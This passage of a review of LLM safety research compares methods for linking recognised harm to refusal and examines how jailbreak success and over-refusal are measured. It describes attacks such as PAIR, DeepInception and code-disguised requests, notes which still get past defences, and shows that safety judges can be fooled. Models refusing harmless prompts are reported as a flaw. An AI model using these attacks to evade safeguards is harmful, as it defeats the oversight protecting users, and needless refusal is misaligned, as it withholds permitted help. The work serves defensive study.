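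They use these patterns to explain why LLM-VA did not come first on four of the models. They say Qwen3-14B needed more rounds, while the other three were over-modified, meaning that repeated edits had begun to damage them. The results on other abilities support the over-modification explanation, because those three models kept the least of their original performance (91.8% for Phi-4-4B, 92.1% for Phi-3.5-4B and 93.2% for Mistral-7B).

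However, LLM-VA keeps the model from the best validation round, so a decline after round 19 should not affect the final result. Over-modification could still limit a model's performance if the damage began before the alignment was complete, since even the best round would then be a compromise. Another possibility is that LLM-VA sometimes chose the wrong round because the validation set had only 200 prompts. Comparing the chosen round with the round that did best on a much larger set of prompts could test the researchers' explanation.

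Zhang and colleagues also suggest that smaller and weaker models are more easily over-modified. Size can't be the whole reason, because LLM-VA came first on Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of the twelve models, and on Qwen3-4B, which is much smaller than Mistral-7B, and retained more than 95% of the performance of each. The Phi and Mistral models may have something else in common, such as less redundancy in the components LLM-VA edits, but the experiments don't identify it.

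The last ablation varied the number of edited components from 30 to 60. For most models, F1 rose and then fell as more components were edited. Too few edits left the alignment incomplete, and the researchers attribute the later decline to overfitting. Performance on other tasks stayed stable until the selection began to include components in early layers, then dropped sharply. Early layers do basic processing that all later layers depend on, so editing them affects far more than refusal. The best number differed between models, from 30 components in Phi-3.5-4B to 60 in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B.

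### How large is the margin of error?

With 50 test prompts per dataset, a single response changes a model's error rate by 2 percentage points. If a model fails on a share $p$ of $n$ test prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Each model has 50 test prompts from every dataset, or 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in total. The margins in percentage points are:

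| Measured error rate | One dataset (50 prompts) | Two datasets combined (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±8.3 | ±5.9 |
| 20% | ±11.1 | ±7.8 |
| 50% | ±13.9 | ±9.8 |

The formula is unreliable when error rates are close to 0% or 100%. A model that fails on none of the 50 prompts in a dataset could still have a true error rate of about 7%. Changes are harder to measure than single rates. If a model's error rate on one dataset fell from 50% to 30%, the margin on the difference would be about ±19 points, treating the two measurements as independent. Counting how many individual responses changed would give a narrower margin, because the original and edited models answered the same prompts.

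The same reasoning applies to F1. Suppose that an edited model answers 78 of the 100 harmless prompts and 25 of the 100 harmful ones. Its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 78}{2 \times 78 + 25 + 22} = 0.77$$

This score has a standard error of about 0.03 because of the uncertainty in the two counts, so its margin of error is about ±0.06. A gap of a few hundredths between two methods on one model could therefore be chance. This makes the eight wins in twelve weaker evidence, and some of the four exceptions may need no explanation.

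The averages over twelve models are more reliable. If the models' errors were independent, the margin on the average F1 would shrink to about ±0.02. The models probably share many test prompts, so their errors are correlated and the true margin is between 0.02 and 0.06. The rise from 0.56 to 0.77 is much larger than that. The lead of 0.08 over AlphaSteer is probably real for these datasets and settings, but much less certain.

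These margins account only for the choice of test prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once with a fixed random seed and acknowledge that they did no significance tests. A different split would change the training prompts, and therefore the vectors, the selected components and the best round. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can measure this variation by repeating the procedure on several random splits.

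## How does fine-tuning link recognised harm to refusal?

LLM-VA calculates its edit from a formula, whereas fine-tuning uses gradient descent to find weights that reduce a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to some goal. A loss can combine several goals, such as refusing attacks and leaving ordinary answers unchanged, but a low loss on the training prompts doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on new ones.

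The methods in this section all use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each chosen weight matrix. Two of them also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

### Circuit Breakers and RepBend

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. If $h_{\text{old}}$ is an activation in the original model and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the corresponding one in the trained model, the two losses are

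$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\|$$

The first loss term applies to harmful text and reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The second applies to ordinary conversations and keeps their activations close to the original ones. Because safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests, the researchers often train on the harmful answer without the request. The model therefore learns to react to harmful content as it writes it, whatever the prompt.

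On Llama-3-8B, this training cut the average attack success rate over ten test settings from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no change in general ability. Refusals of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues also tested an unchanged model that was stopped whenever a linear classifier detected harm in the reply's activations. At a similar rate of false alarms, this lowered attack success over five settings from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 3.1% for the trained model. Detecting harm during the reply therefore provides much of the protection, although these attackers did not try to fool the classifier.

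RepBend, the method of Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, uses a loss with four terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\| - \alpha\,\|v_u\| - \beta\,\text{sim}(A_u) + \gamma\,\text{KL}$$

Training shrinks $v_s$, the change in activations on safe text, and enlarges $v_u$, the change on harmful answers. The term $\text{sim}(A_u)$, the average cosine similarity among activations for harmful requests, encourages a consistent response to them. The KL term keeps the model's word probabilities on safe text close to the original ones.

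Yousefpour and colleagues report that, for Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate across eight benchmarks fell from 34.0% to 3.1%, while compliance on XSTest changed little, from 85.1% to 84.1%. They acknowledge that the results can be sensitive to the weights of the loss terms and that the model sometimes produces gibberish. When they forced it to begin a reply with a compliant phrase, it continued with random tokens.

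Gibberish is an understandable side effect, because both methods train the model mainly to avoid certain activations. An activation with 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it, and most of them need not represent anything later layers can use. Zou and colleagues suggested moving harmful activations towards a refusal direction instead, but left this to future work. HARC similarly gives the activations a target.

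### HARC's losses

HARC uses the four directions described earlier, two for the prompt and two for the reply. At a chosen layer, it measures two cosines in the prompt:

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{inst}},\, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{post}},\, v_{\text{ref}})$$

where $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the activation at the last token of the instruction and $h_{\text{post}}$ is the activation at the template token just before the reply. The losses for a harmful prompt and a harmless prompt are

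$$L_h = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_b = \max(0,\ p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ p_{\text{ref}})$$

These are hinge losses, which fall linearly until the target is met and then stay at zero. With the margin $m = 0.5$ that Chua and colleagues use, a harmful prompt stops contributing to the loss when both cosines reach 0.5, and a harmless prompt stops when both are zero or negative.

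The same losses apply to the reply, using the average activation over its first 32 tokens and the two reply directions. Two further terms act on the text itself. A cross-entropy term trains the model to write a refusal to each harmful prompt, and a KL term keeps its word probabilities close to the original model's when it answers harmless prompts. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{reply}} + L_{\text{refusal text}} + 10\,\text{KL}$$

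The KL term has the largest weight because Chua and colleagues consider general ability the easiest thing to damage in fine-tuning.

For example, at one layer, a harmful prompt might have $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. The model then registers the harm but is not close to refusing, and $L_h = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$. A harmless prompt with cosines of $-0.1$ and $0.2$ has $L_b = 0 + 0.2 = 0.2$. The average prompt loss is 0.35.

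Now suppose the original model divides its probability between two possible next words as 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model as 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.09$$

which adds about 0.9 to the total after weighting. If the reply loss is 0.25 and the refusal-text loss is 0.3, the total is $0.35 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.8$, and half of it comes from a moderate change in how the model answers harmless prompts.

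While a hinge term is active, its gradient with respect to the activation has size $\sin\theta/\|h\|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the direction. For a given activation length, the gradient is largest when this angle is a right angle, so it is large for harmful training prompts whose activations have no component along the direction.

A cosine of 0.5 is a demanding target. For the reply, HARC compares one average activation with both directions. If the directions were perpendicular, a cosine of 0.5 with each would put $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 50\%$ of the activation's squared length in the plane they span. Chua and colleagues say that HARC preserves other abilities because it is confined to this plane. The hinge losses measure only projections onto these directions, but the adapters modify the attention and MLP matrices, and nothing restricts their effects to the plane.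 The KL term is a more direct reason to expect ordinary behaviour to survive.

The reply loss also depends on the replies used in training. Chua and colleagues pair the harmful training prompts with refusals. If the reply loss averages over those refusals, it strengthens the harm signal while the model is refusing, but does not directly train the model to abandon a harmful answer it has started.

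### Choosing layers and updating the directions

HARC scores each layer by multiplying four quantities:

$$\text{score} = \sigma_p\,\sigma_r\,c_h\,c_r$$

The first two, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_r$, are 1 minus the absolute cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions, in the prompt and in the reply respectively. The other two, $c_h$ and $c_r$, are the absolute cosines between the prompt and reply versions of the harmfulness direction and of the refusal direction. A layer scores well when its harmfulness and refusal directions are close to orthogonal and each direction is similar in the prompt and the reply.

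In Qwen2.5-7B, the reported cosines give a score of about 0.03 at layer 27 and 0.01 at layer 12, out of a maximum of 1. Scores this low can be used to rank layers, but they don't show that any layer has a clean four-direction structure.

Chua and colleagues exclude the first and last few layers, leaving layers 4 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4 to 24 of 28 in Qwen. Training starts with the two highest-scoring layers and increases to four over the first 1,000 steps. The four selected were layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen, the last four allowed in each model, so the cut-off may have influenced the choice as much as the score did.

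Training also changes the activations from which the directions came. Every 200 steps, HARC extracts new directions from the current model and blends them with the old ones:

$$v \leftarrow \text{normalise}\,(0.7\,v_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{fresh}})$$

If we ignore the rescaling, the original direction's weight falls to $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.1% by the end of training at step 4,000. The final targets therefore come almost entirely from the model that HARC has been changing.

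### Does the training link the two signals?

HARC's hinge losses add separate penalties for the harm cosine and the refusal cosine, and neither penalty depends on the other cosine. Harmful prompts with harm and refusal cosines of $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, 0.5)$ and $(0.25, 0.25)$ all have a loss of 0.5. The model could therefore reduce the loss by learning to adjust each cosine separately on the training prompts, without making refusal depend on harm. LLM-VA's equation, in contrast, ties the projections together for every input to an edited component. Measurements are needed to show whether HARC links refusal to harm on new prompts.

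Chua and colleagues compared the cosine between the prompt's harmfulness and refusal directions before and after training. In Llama, the cosine rose clearly in the trained layers, with a peak at layer 27, and stayed higher in later layers, but changed little in earlier ones. Qwen showed the same pattern around its own trained layers. The researchers plot these results without giving the values.

The rise in similarity between the two directions is informative because no term in the loss rewards it. One possible cause is that the same adapter acts at every token, so a change that raises the harm signal at the last instruction token may also affect the template token. But this similarity does not show that one signal causes the other.

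The projections of jailbreak prompts are stronger evidence. Before training, persona prompts and automated rewrites each activated only one of Llama's two prompt directions. After training, they moved towards the region of ordinary harmful prompts, which activate both. HARC had trained on plain harmful prompts, so the change carried over to new kinds of input. Requests disguised as code, however, stayed among the harmless prompts.

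In the reply, ordinary harmful prompts, persona prompts and rewrites merged into one group, separate from harmless prompts. The trained model now refuses most of these harmful requests, so the grouping may partly reflect similar wording in its refusals. A more direct test of the link between recognised harm and refusal would be to weaken the harm signal in the trained model and check whether it refuses less often.

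### Main results

Chua and colleagues tested HARC with four attacks on 100 harmful requests each. PAIR rewrites a request automatically, PAP makes it persuasive, DeepInception hides it in layers of fiction and CodeAttack disguises it as code. A judge model, GPT-4o, graded each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Their "attack success rate" is the average grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

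$$\text{attack score} = \frac{\text{average grade} - 1}{4}$$

A score of 0.1 could mean that 10% of responses complied fully, or that 40% received a grade of 2, which covers warnings and general information. The score is therefore not the share of attacks that succeeded.

The comparison includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same refusals and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. The refusal columns show the share of harmless prompts refused in XSTest and CoCoNot, a benchmark that tests when models should decline requests. The ability score averages five tests of knowledge, maths, coding, instruction-following and conversation.

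| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attack score | Llama: refused | Llama: ability | Qwen2.5-7B: attack score | Qwen: refused | Qwen: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% / 7.4% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% / 9.4% | 0.714 |
| SFT | 0.157 | 23.9% / 27.5% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% / 40.9% | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% / 22.1% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% / 15.4% | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% / 5.4% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% / 8.1% | 0.701 |
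| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% / 80.5% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100% / 100% | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% / 26.2% | 0.559 | 0.589 | 12.6% / 13.4% | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% / 8.1% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% / 4.2% | 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% / 19.5% | 0.660 | 0.260 | 5.7% / 9.4% | 0.711 |

HARC sharply lowers the attack score on both Llama and Qwen without reducing average ability. It also reduces refusals on XSTest. On CoCoNot, refusals rise slightly in Llama and fall by more than half in Qwen. Used alone, DPO and RepBend reach lower attack scores than HARC on Llama, as does RepBend on Qwen, but they refuse far more harmless prompts.

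The size of the drop varied greatly between attacks, which the averages don't show. On PAIR, PAP and DeepInception together, the score fell from 0.457 to 0.027 in Llama and from 0.704 to 0.063 in Qwen. On CodeAttack, it fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen.

Circuit Breakers comes close to HARC on Llama, where their averages differ by 0.028. Each average is based on 400 responses, and if these were independent, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 0.04. HARC's clearest advantage on Llama is its lower refusal rate on XSTest. On Qwen, Circuit Breakers barely helped against attacks, even after Chua and colleagues trained it for longer and tried other layers. The method may need more adjustment for Qwen than they gave it.

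RepBend's near-total refusal is hard to reconcile with the results of Yousefpour and colleagues, who found almost no change on XSTest. Chua and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code did not run with their software, and their formula squares the two distances:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|^2 - \alpha\,\|v_u\|^2 \quad \text{instead of} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\| - \alpha\,\|v_u\|$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the squared formula does more than the original to disrupt harmful activations, and less to keep safe ones stable when they have drifted only slightly. The original formula pushes harmful activations away with a constant strength of 0.5. The squared formula pushes with a strength equal to the distance already moved, so at a distance of 10 the push is 20 times as strong. When safe activations have drifted by 0.1, it pulls them back with a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

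Other differences may also contribute. The two groups used different versions of Llama, and Yousefpour and colleagues scored 450 XSTest prompts, whereas Chua and colleagues used only the 250 safe ones. The 100% refusal rates for Qwen may not represent ordinary refusals, because the judge was instructed to count off-topic and empty replies as refusals. After RepBend, Qwen scored 0.4% for following instructions, which suggests that its replies had broken down. When Yousefpour and colleagues applied RepBend to Qwen2.5-14B, its XSTest score fell only from 86.7% to 82.2%, so this row is weak evidence about the original method.

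Adding DPO after HARC lowered the average attack score in Llama but raised it in Qwen. In Llama, the scores for three attacks fell to zero and the CodeAttack score fell to 0.060, but refusals on CoCoNot more than doubled. In Qwen, the CodeAttack score fell from 0.340 to 0.190, but the PAIR score rose from 0.140 to 0.350. DPO has no term that preserves the link between harm and refusal, so it may have undone part of HARC's training.

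### Which losses are responsible?

Chua and colleagues added the losses one at a time to separate their effects. These averages leave out DeepInception, so they differ from those in the main table. The second figure in each cell is the share of XSTest prompts refused.

| Training losses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.492 / 10.9% | 0.631 / 9.1% |
| Refusal text | 0.180 / 23.9% | 0.312 / 33.9% |
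| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 / 6.5% | 0.400 / 9.6% |
| These two and the prompt loss | 0.120 / 3.9% | 0.147 / 5.7% |
| These two and the reply loss | 0.113 / 7.8% | 0.217 / 10.4% |
| All four | 0.120 / 3.5% | 0.173 / 2.6% |

The KL term causes most of the drop in over-refusal compared with training on refusal text alone, but it also weakens the defence. Adding either hinge loss then cuts the attack score by about half or more. This is the best evidence that acting on the directions helps, because the rows with and without the hinge losses share the same refusal text and KL term.

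The case for using both hinge losses is weaker. Models trained with both resist attacks no better than those trained with the prompt loss alone, and Qwen does slightly worse. Chua and colleagues argue that both losses are needed for the overall balance, since the combination gives the lowest refusal rate on XSTest. But in Llama that rate drops only from 3.9% to 3.5%, or about one prompt, compared with a drop from 5.7% to 2.6% in Qwen, or seven or eight prompts.

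The CodeAttack results also do not consistently support the reasoning behind the reply loss. If the harm signal appears only in the reply, the reply loss should work better than the prompt loss against requests disguised as code. It did in Llama, where the CodeAttack score (lower is better) was 0.220 with the reply loss and 0.270 with the prompt loss, but not in Qwen, where the scores were 0.330 and 0.270.

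Both tables report results from one training run per method. Chua and colleagues also trained HARC with three random seeds and found little variation, so its large improvements over the original models are unlikely to come from a lucky run. They did not retrain the competing methods with other seeds, and extra seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 100 prompts per attack. Small gaps between methods, or between versions of the loss, are therefore uncertain.

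### Larger models

HARC also lowered the attack scores of models about ten times as large, but over-refusal increased:

| Model | Attack score | CodeAttack alone | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

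Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal as close to the original level. That is reasonable for Llama on XSTest but not for Qwen on CoCoNot, where the rate rose more than fivefold. The large models started with very few needless refusals, so HARC had more room to raise the rate than to lower it. The table includes no competing methods, so we can't tell from it whether HARC keeps its advantage over them at this size.

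### GOAL: separating harmless prompts from harmful ones

HARC's harmless training prompts are ordinary conversations, so the model learns little from its loss about harmless questions that sound dangerous. GOAL focuses on these questions. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind non-linear steering, present it in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They ask why models still refuse such questions after training on correct answers to them.

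The team's explanation is partly based on gradients. The gradient of an example's loss is the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The team found that gradients from harmful examples resemble one another, probably because refusals are so repetitive, and therefore add up strongly. For a harmless question that sounds dangerous, these gradients are more similar to the gradient for refusing it than to the gradient for answering it. Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore make the model more likely to refuse the harmless question too.

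GOAL collects the gradients of 200 harmful examples and finds the ten directions that best summarise them. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, it changes the gradient $g$ of each dangerous-sounding harmless example to

$$\tilde g = g - V V^{\top} g$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the loss on the harmful examples has the gradient $(1, 0)$, and the loss on a harmless question with its correct answer has the gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against the second gradient lowers the question's loss by about $\eta$. It also lowers the loss on the harmful examples by $0.6\eta$, which strengthens refusal. GOAL uses $(0, 0.8)$ instead, so the question's loss falls by only $0.64\eta$, but the step no longer strengthens refusal.

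According to the team's analysis, the pull towards refusal comes from the gradients of the harmful examples. The projection stops the harmless examples from adding to this pull, but it does not change the harmful examples' gradients, so the pull remains. Whether this is enough has to be tested by experiment.

In Llama-2-7B, activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that sound dangerous look separate at layer 13 but increasingly overlap in later layers. The second part of GOAL applies a contrastive loss to the final layer's activations, which draws those for the same kind of prompt together and pushes the two kinds apart.

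Chen and colleagues trained on 500 examples, including 100 harmless questions likely to be refused. The table gives the shares of harmless prompts answered in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult part of OR-Bench, and in CoCoNot. The last figure in each cell is the share of safe replies to 516 harmful prompts. The training data included some OR-Bench-Hard questions, but none from the test set or CoCoNot.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
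|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% / 72.0% / 99.8% | 62.3% / 76.5% / 97.5% |
| SFT on the same examples | 66.0% / 88.1% / 97.9% | 58.1% / 81.0% / 97.7% |
| Gradient projection only | 72.0% / 88.9% / 98.1% | 66.0% / 86.0% / 98.5% |
| Contrastive loss only | 69.0% / 88.4% / 98.5% | 64.0% / 83.9% / 97.9% |
| GOAL | 77.0% / 90.2% / 98.6% | 70.1% / 88.1% / 98.8% |

Most of Llama's improvement comes from training on suitable examples. GOAL adds 11 points on OR-Bench-Hard but only 2 on CoCoNot, or about 8 of its 379 prompts. In Gemma, where ordinary fine-tuning slightly worsened the OR-Bench-Hard score, GOAL adds 12 points on that benchmark and 7 on CoCoNot. Each part helps on its own in both models, so the projection appears useful even though it does not remove the pull from harmful examples.

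HARC strengthens refusal when the model represents a prompt as harmful. Vector alignment also makes a model refuse any harmless prompt that it represents as harmful. GOAL addresses this weakness by trying to keep the model from representing harmless prompts this way. Its safety results provide less evidence about jailbreaks, because the original models already gave safe replies to at least 97% of the harmful prompts in the table.

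## How are harmful answers and needless refusals measured?

A safety result depends on the prompts, the judge that labels the responses, and the formula that turns the labels into a score. Changing any of these can reverse which of two methods scores better.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark for harmful output is a list of requests that a model should refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these requests that the model answers. Researchers can send the requests as written or rewrite them with an attack such as PAIR, so the same benchmark can give very different rates. A benchmark for over-refusal is a list of harmless prompts, and the over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share that the model refuses.

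| Benchmark | Contents | Use in studies of safety directions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Blunt harmful requests | Source of HARC's harmfulness and refusal directions | Most chat models already refuse nearly all of it |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests, sorted by topic and type | Audits of judge models | Responses to some requests are hard to judge |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests | Starting point for the four attacks on HARC | One response changes a rate by a full point |
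| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, with a judge that grades replies | Scores for AlphaSteer and non-linear steering | The judge can flag harmless replies |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests, with a judge based on Mistral-7B | Labels for validating an internal safety score | The judge's yes-or-no verdict hides partial compliance |
| S-Eval | Risky requests and attacks, in separate parts | Training and testing LLM-VA | LLM-VA used only selected hard prompts |
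| XSTest | 250 safe prompts with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones | Most tests of over-refusal | Small, and studies use different subsets |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that sound risky, plus harmful ones | Tests of non-linear steering and GOAL | Many "harmless" labels are open to dispute |
| CoCoNot | Requests that test when a model should decline | Tests of HARC and GOAL | Covers reasons for declining other than safety |
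| ORFuzzSet | Prompts from an automated search for over-refusals | Training and testing LLM-VA | The search looks for failures, so refusal rates run high |

Studies that report results on the same benchmark may not have scored the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues' XSTest percentages correspond to 181 safe prompts, not 250. Chua and colleagues state that they used all 250, but several of their rates are impossible with that number. A refusal rate of 10.9%, for example, would require 27.25 refusals. Nearly all their XSTest rates match whole numbers of refusals out of 230, so about 20 prompts may not have been scored.

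A more serious problem is that nearly half of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts count as harmful under other criteria, according to Zhang and colleagues. If those criteria are right, a model that refused exactly the harmful prompts would have an ORR close to 50% without refusing anything needlessly. Five of the twelve unmodified models they tested had rates between 40% and 49% on OR-Bench. Without agreed labels, we can't tell how many of those refusals were mistakes.

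The evidence against OR-Bench comes from the project that produced ORFuzzSet. All five researchers behind LLM-VA worked on that project, and two also worked on S-Eval. They therefore trained and tested LLM-VA largely on benchmarks whose definition of harm they had helped set. This is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but it makes tests on other people's benchmarks more important.

### Which benchmarks are nearly saturated?

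A benchmark is saturated when most models score so well that it can't show improvement. Benchmarks of plain harmful requests are nearly saturated for unmodified chat models of 3 to 15 billion parameters. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ten of the twelve models answered fewer than 1% of AdvBench prompts. The exceptions were Phi-3.5-4B, at 2.1%, and Mistral-7B, at 54.4%. Every model except Mistral answered less than 2% of the unsafe half of XSTest and between 2% and 7% of the harmful part of OR-Bench.

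The over-refusal benchmarks are less saturated. The same twelve models refused between 4% and 29% of safe XSTest prompts and between 7% and 81% of OR-Bench prompts. Mistral, which was the worst at refusing harmful requests, had the lowest refusal rate on both. These results cover small open models from 2024 and 2025, and don't show how the largest current models would score.

When a model already refuses nearly every prompt in a benchmark, adding attacks can make the test harder. Llama-3.1-8B answers almost no AdvBench prompts as written, but its average attack score was 0.43 when Chua and colleagues applied four attacks to the similar requests in JailbreakBench. Even without attacks, such a benchmark can show whether a weight edit has weakened refusals, since a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 8% would be easy to see.

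### Three ways to label a response

The simplest method is to search the response for typical refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This is fast and repeatable, but it checks only the wording, so a model that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions is counted as refusing, and one that produces gibberish is counted as answering. The second error penalises methods such as Circuit Breakers, which can disrupt harmful replies without producing a refusal.

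Safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and Qwen3Guard, are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or harmful. The LLM-VA study used Qwen3Guard to label every response. These classifiers process the whole response, but they apply a fixed definition of harm learned from their training examples.

A general judge is an ordinary chat model that follows a written rubric. Chua and colleagues gave GPT-4o one rubric for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. Under the rubric for harmless requests, a reply that hedges before giving the requested content counts as an answer, and a reply that mixes content with refusal is classified by whichever makes up more than half of it. Researchers can easily change such rules, and each change affects the measured rate.

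The same five-point scale can give very different results depending on how the grades are summarized. Suppose a judge gives 60 of 100 responses a grade of 1 (refusal) and the other 40 a grade of 3 (partial compliance). Rescaling the average grade, as Chua and colleagues do, gives $(1.8 - 1)/4 = 0.20$. Counting every grade of 3 or more as harmful gives 40%, and counting only full compliance gives 0%.

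### How often are the judges right?

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a fixed set of responses, and report high agreement. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested whether this agreement holds for responses to jailbreaks. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four models (Gemma-3-1B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B), either directly or through one of four attacks. People graded 6,642 of the responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The graders looked at whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

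The researchers compared these grades with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The paper gives two figures, 53% and 57%, for the judges' average accuracy on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing gets 50% right. The HarmBench classifier got 45% right on Llama's responses to direct requests and 58% right on the larger Gemma's.

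Moving the threshold between "safe" and "harmful" would not have helped. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. For JailJudge on Llama's responses, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

These figures cover only hard cases. To save effort, the researchers asked people to grade only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) were harmful, although it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. A judge can therefore score close to chance on this set and still grade most responses correctly in an ordinary test.

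But high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate ASR. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, which a judge labels correctly. Of the other 100, 22 are harmful and 78 are harmless, and the judge labels 57% of each kind correctly. The refusals raise its overall accuracy to 95.7%, but it flags about 13 of the harmful responses and 34 of the harmless ones. The measured ASR is therefore 4.6%, when the true rate is 2.2%.

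False alarms from the judge matter more when an attack can try many times. The study's Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of all the attacks based on the judge's labels, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

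Their correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. It removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful responses that the judge missed, so it can make a model look too safe. They also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request. If each has a probability $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $N$ is harmful is

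$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p = 0.22$, this is 22% for one flagged response, 71% for five and 92% for ten.

Adding more judges is a less reliable solution. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement as 1 minus the entropy of the judges' votes, which is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0 for an even split and about 0.19 when three out of four agree. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. When every other judge had misjudged a response, the remaining judge usually did too, and its accuracy could be as low as 17%. The judges seem to share weaknesses, so their votes are not independent evidence.

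Keeping only the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably chance, because the selection used the same scores. A benchmark made only of easily judged requests would also leave out subtler kinds of harm.

People can also attack judges directly. Gao (2026) released code for such attacks, including a version of GCG, with *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, for use on HarmBench's validation data. Even unintended changes in style can affect judgments. Schwinn and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which starting a response with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

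Judge errors are a particular concern for safety directions, because steering, weight edits and fine-tuning all change how a model phrases its replies. If the judge makes different errors before and after the change, the measured improvement includes that difference. Schwinn and colleagues did not test any defended models, and they warn that the unusual text produced by Circuit Breakers might make judging even harder. They also did not test GPT-4o or Qwen3Guard, the judges used for the HARC and LLM-VA results. Their findings are a reason to check those judges against human labels, but they do not show that the judges were wrong.

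### Two judges and a 100% over-refusal rate

Zhang and colleagues used a single judge because a pair of judges had produced an over-refusal rate of 100%. In that pair, Llama Guard 3 checked whether the model had answered harmful prompts, and OR-Judge, a model from the ORFuzzSet project, checked whether it had refused harmless ones.

If a reply is vague and neither refuses nor helps, a judge of harm may label it a refusal of a harmful prompt because it contains nothing dangerous, and a judge of over-refusal may label it a refusal of a harmless prompt because it contains nothing useful. But if OR-Judge is stricter than the harm judge about what counts as an answer, the labels "answered" and "refused" mean different things for the two kinds of prompt. The answer vector that LLM-VA learns from these labels then partly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, or one judge's standard from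 the other's.

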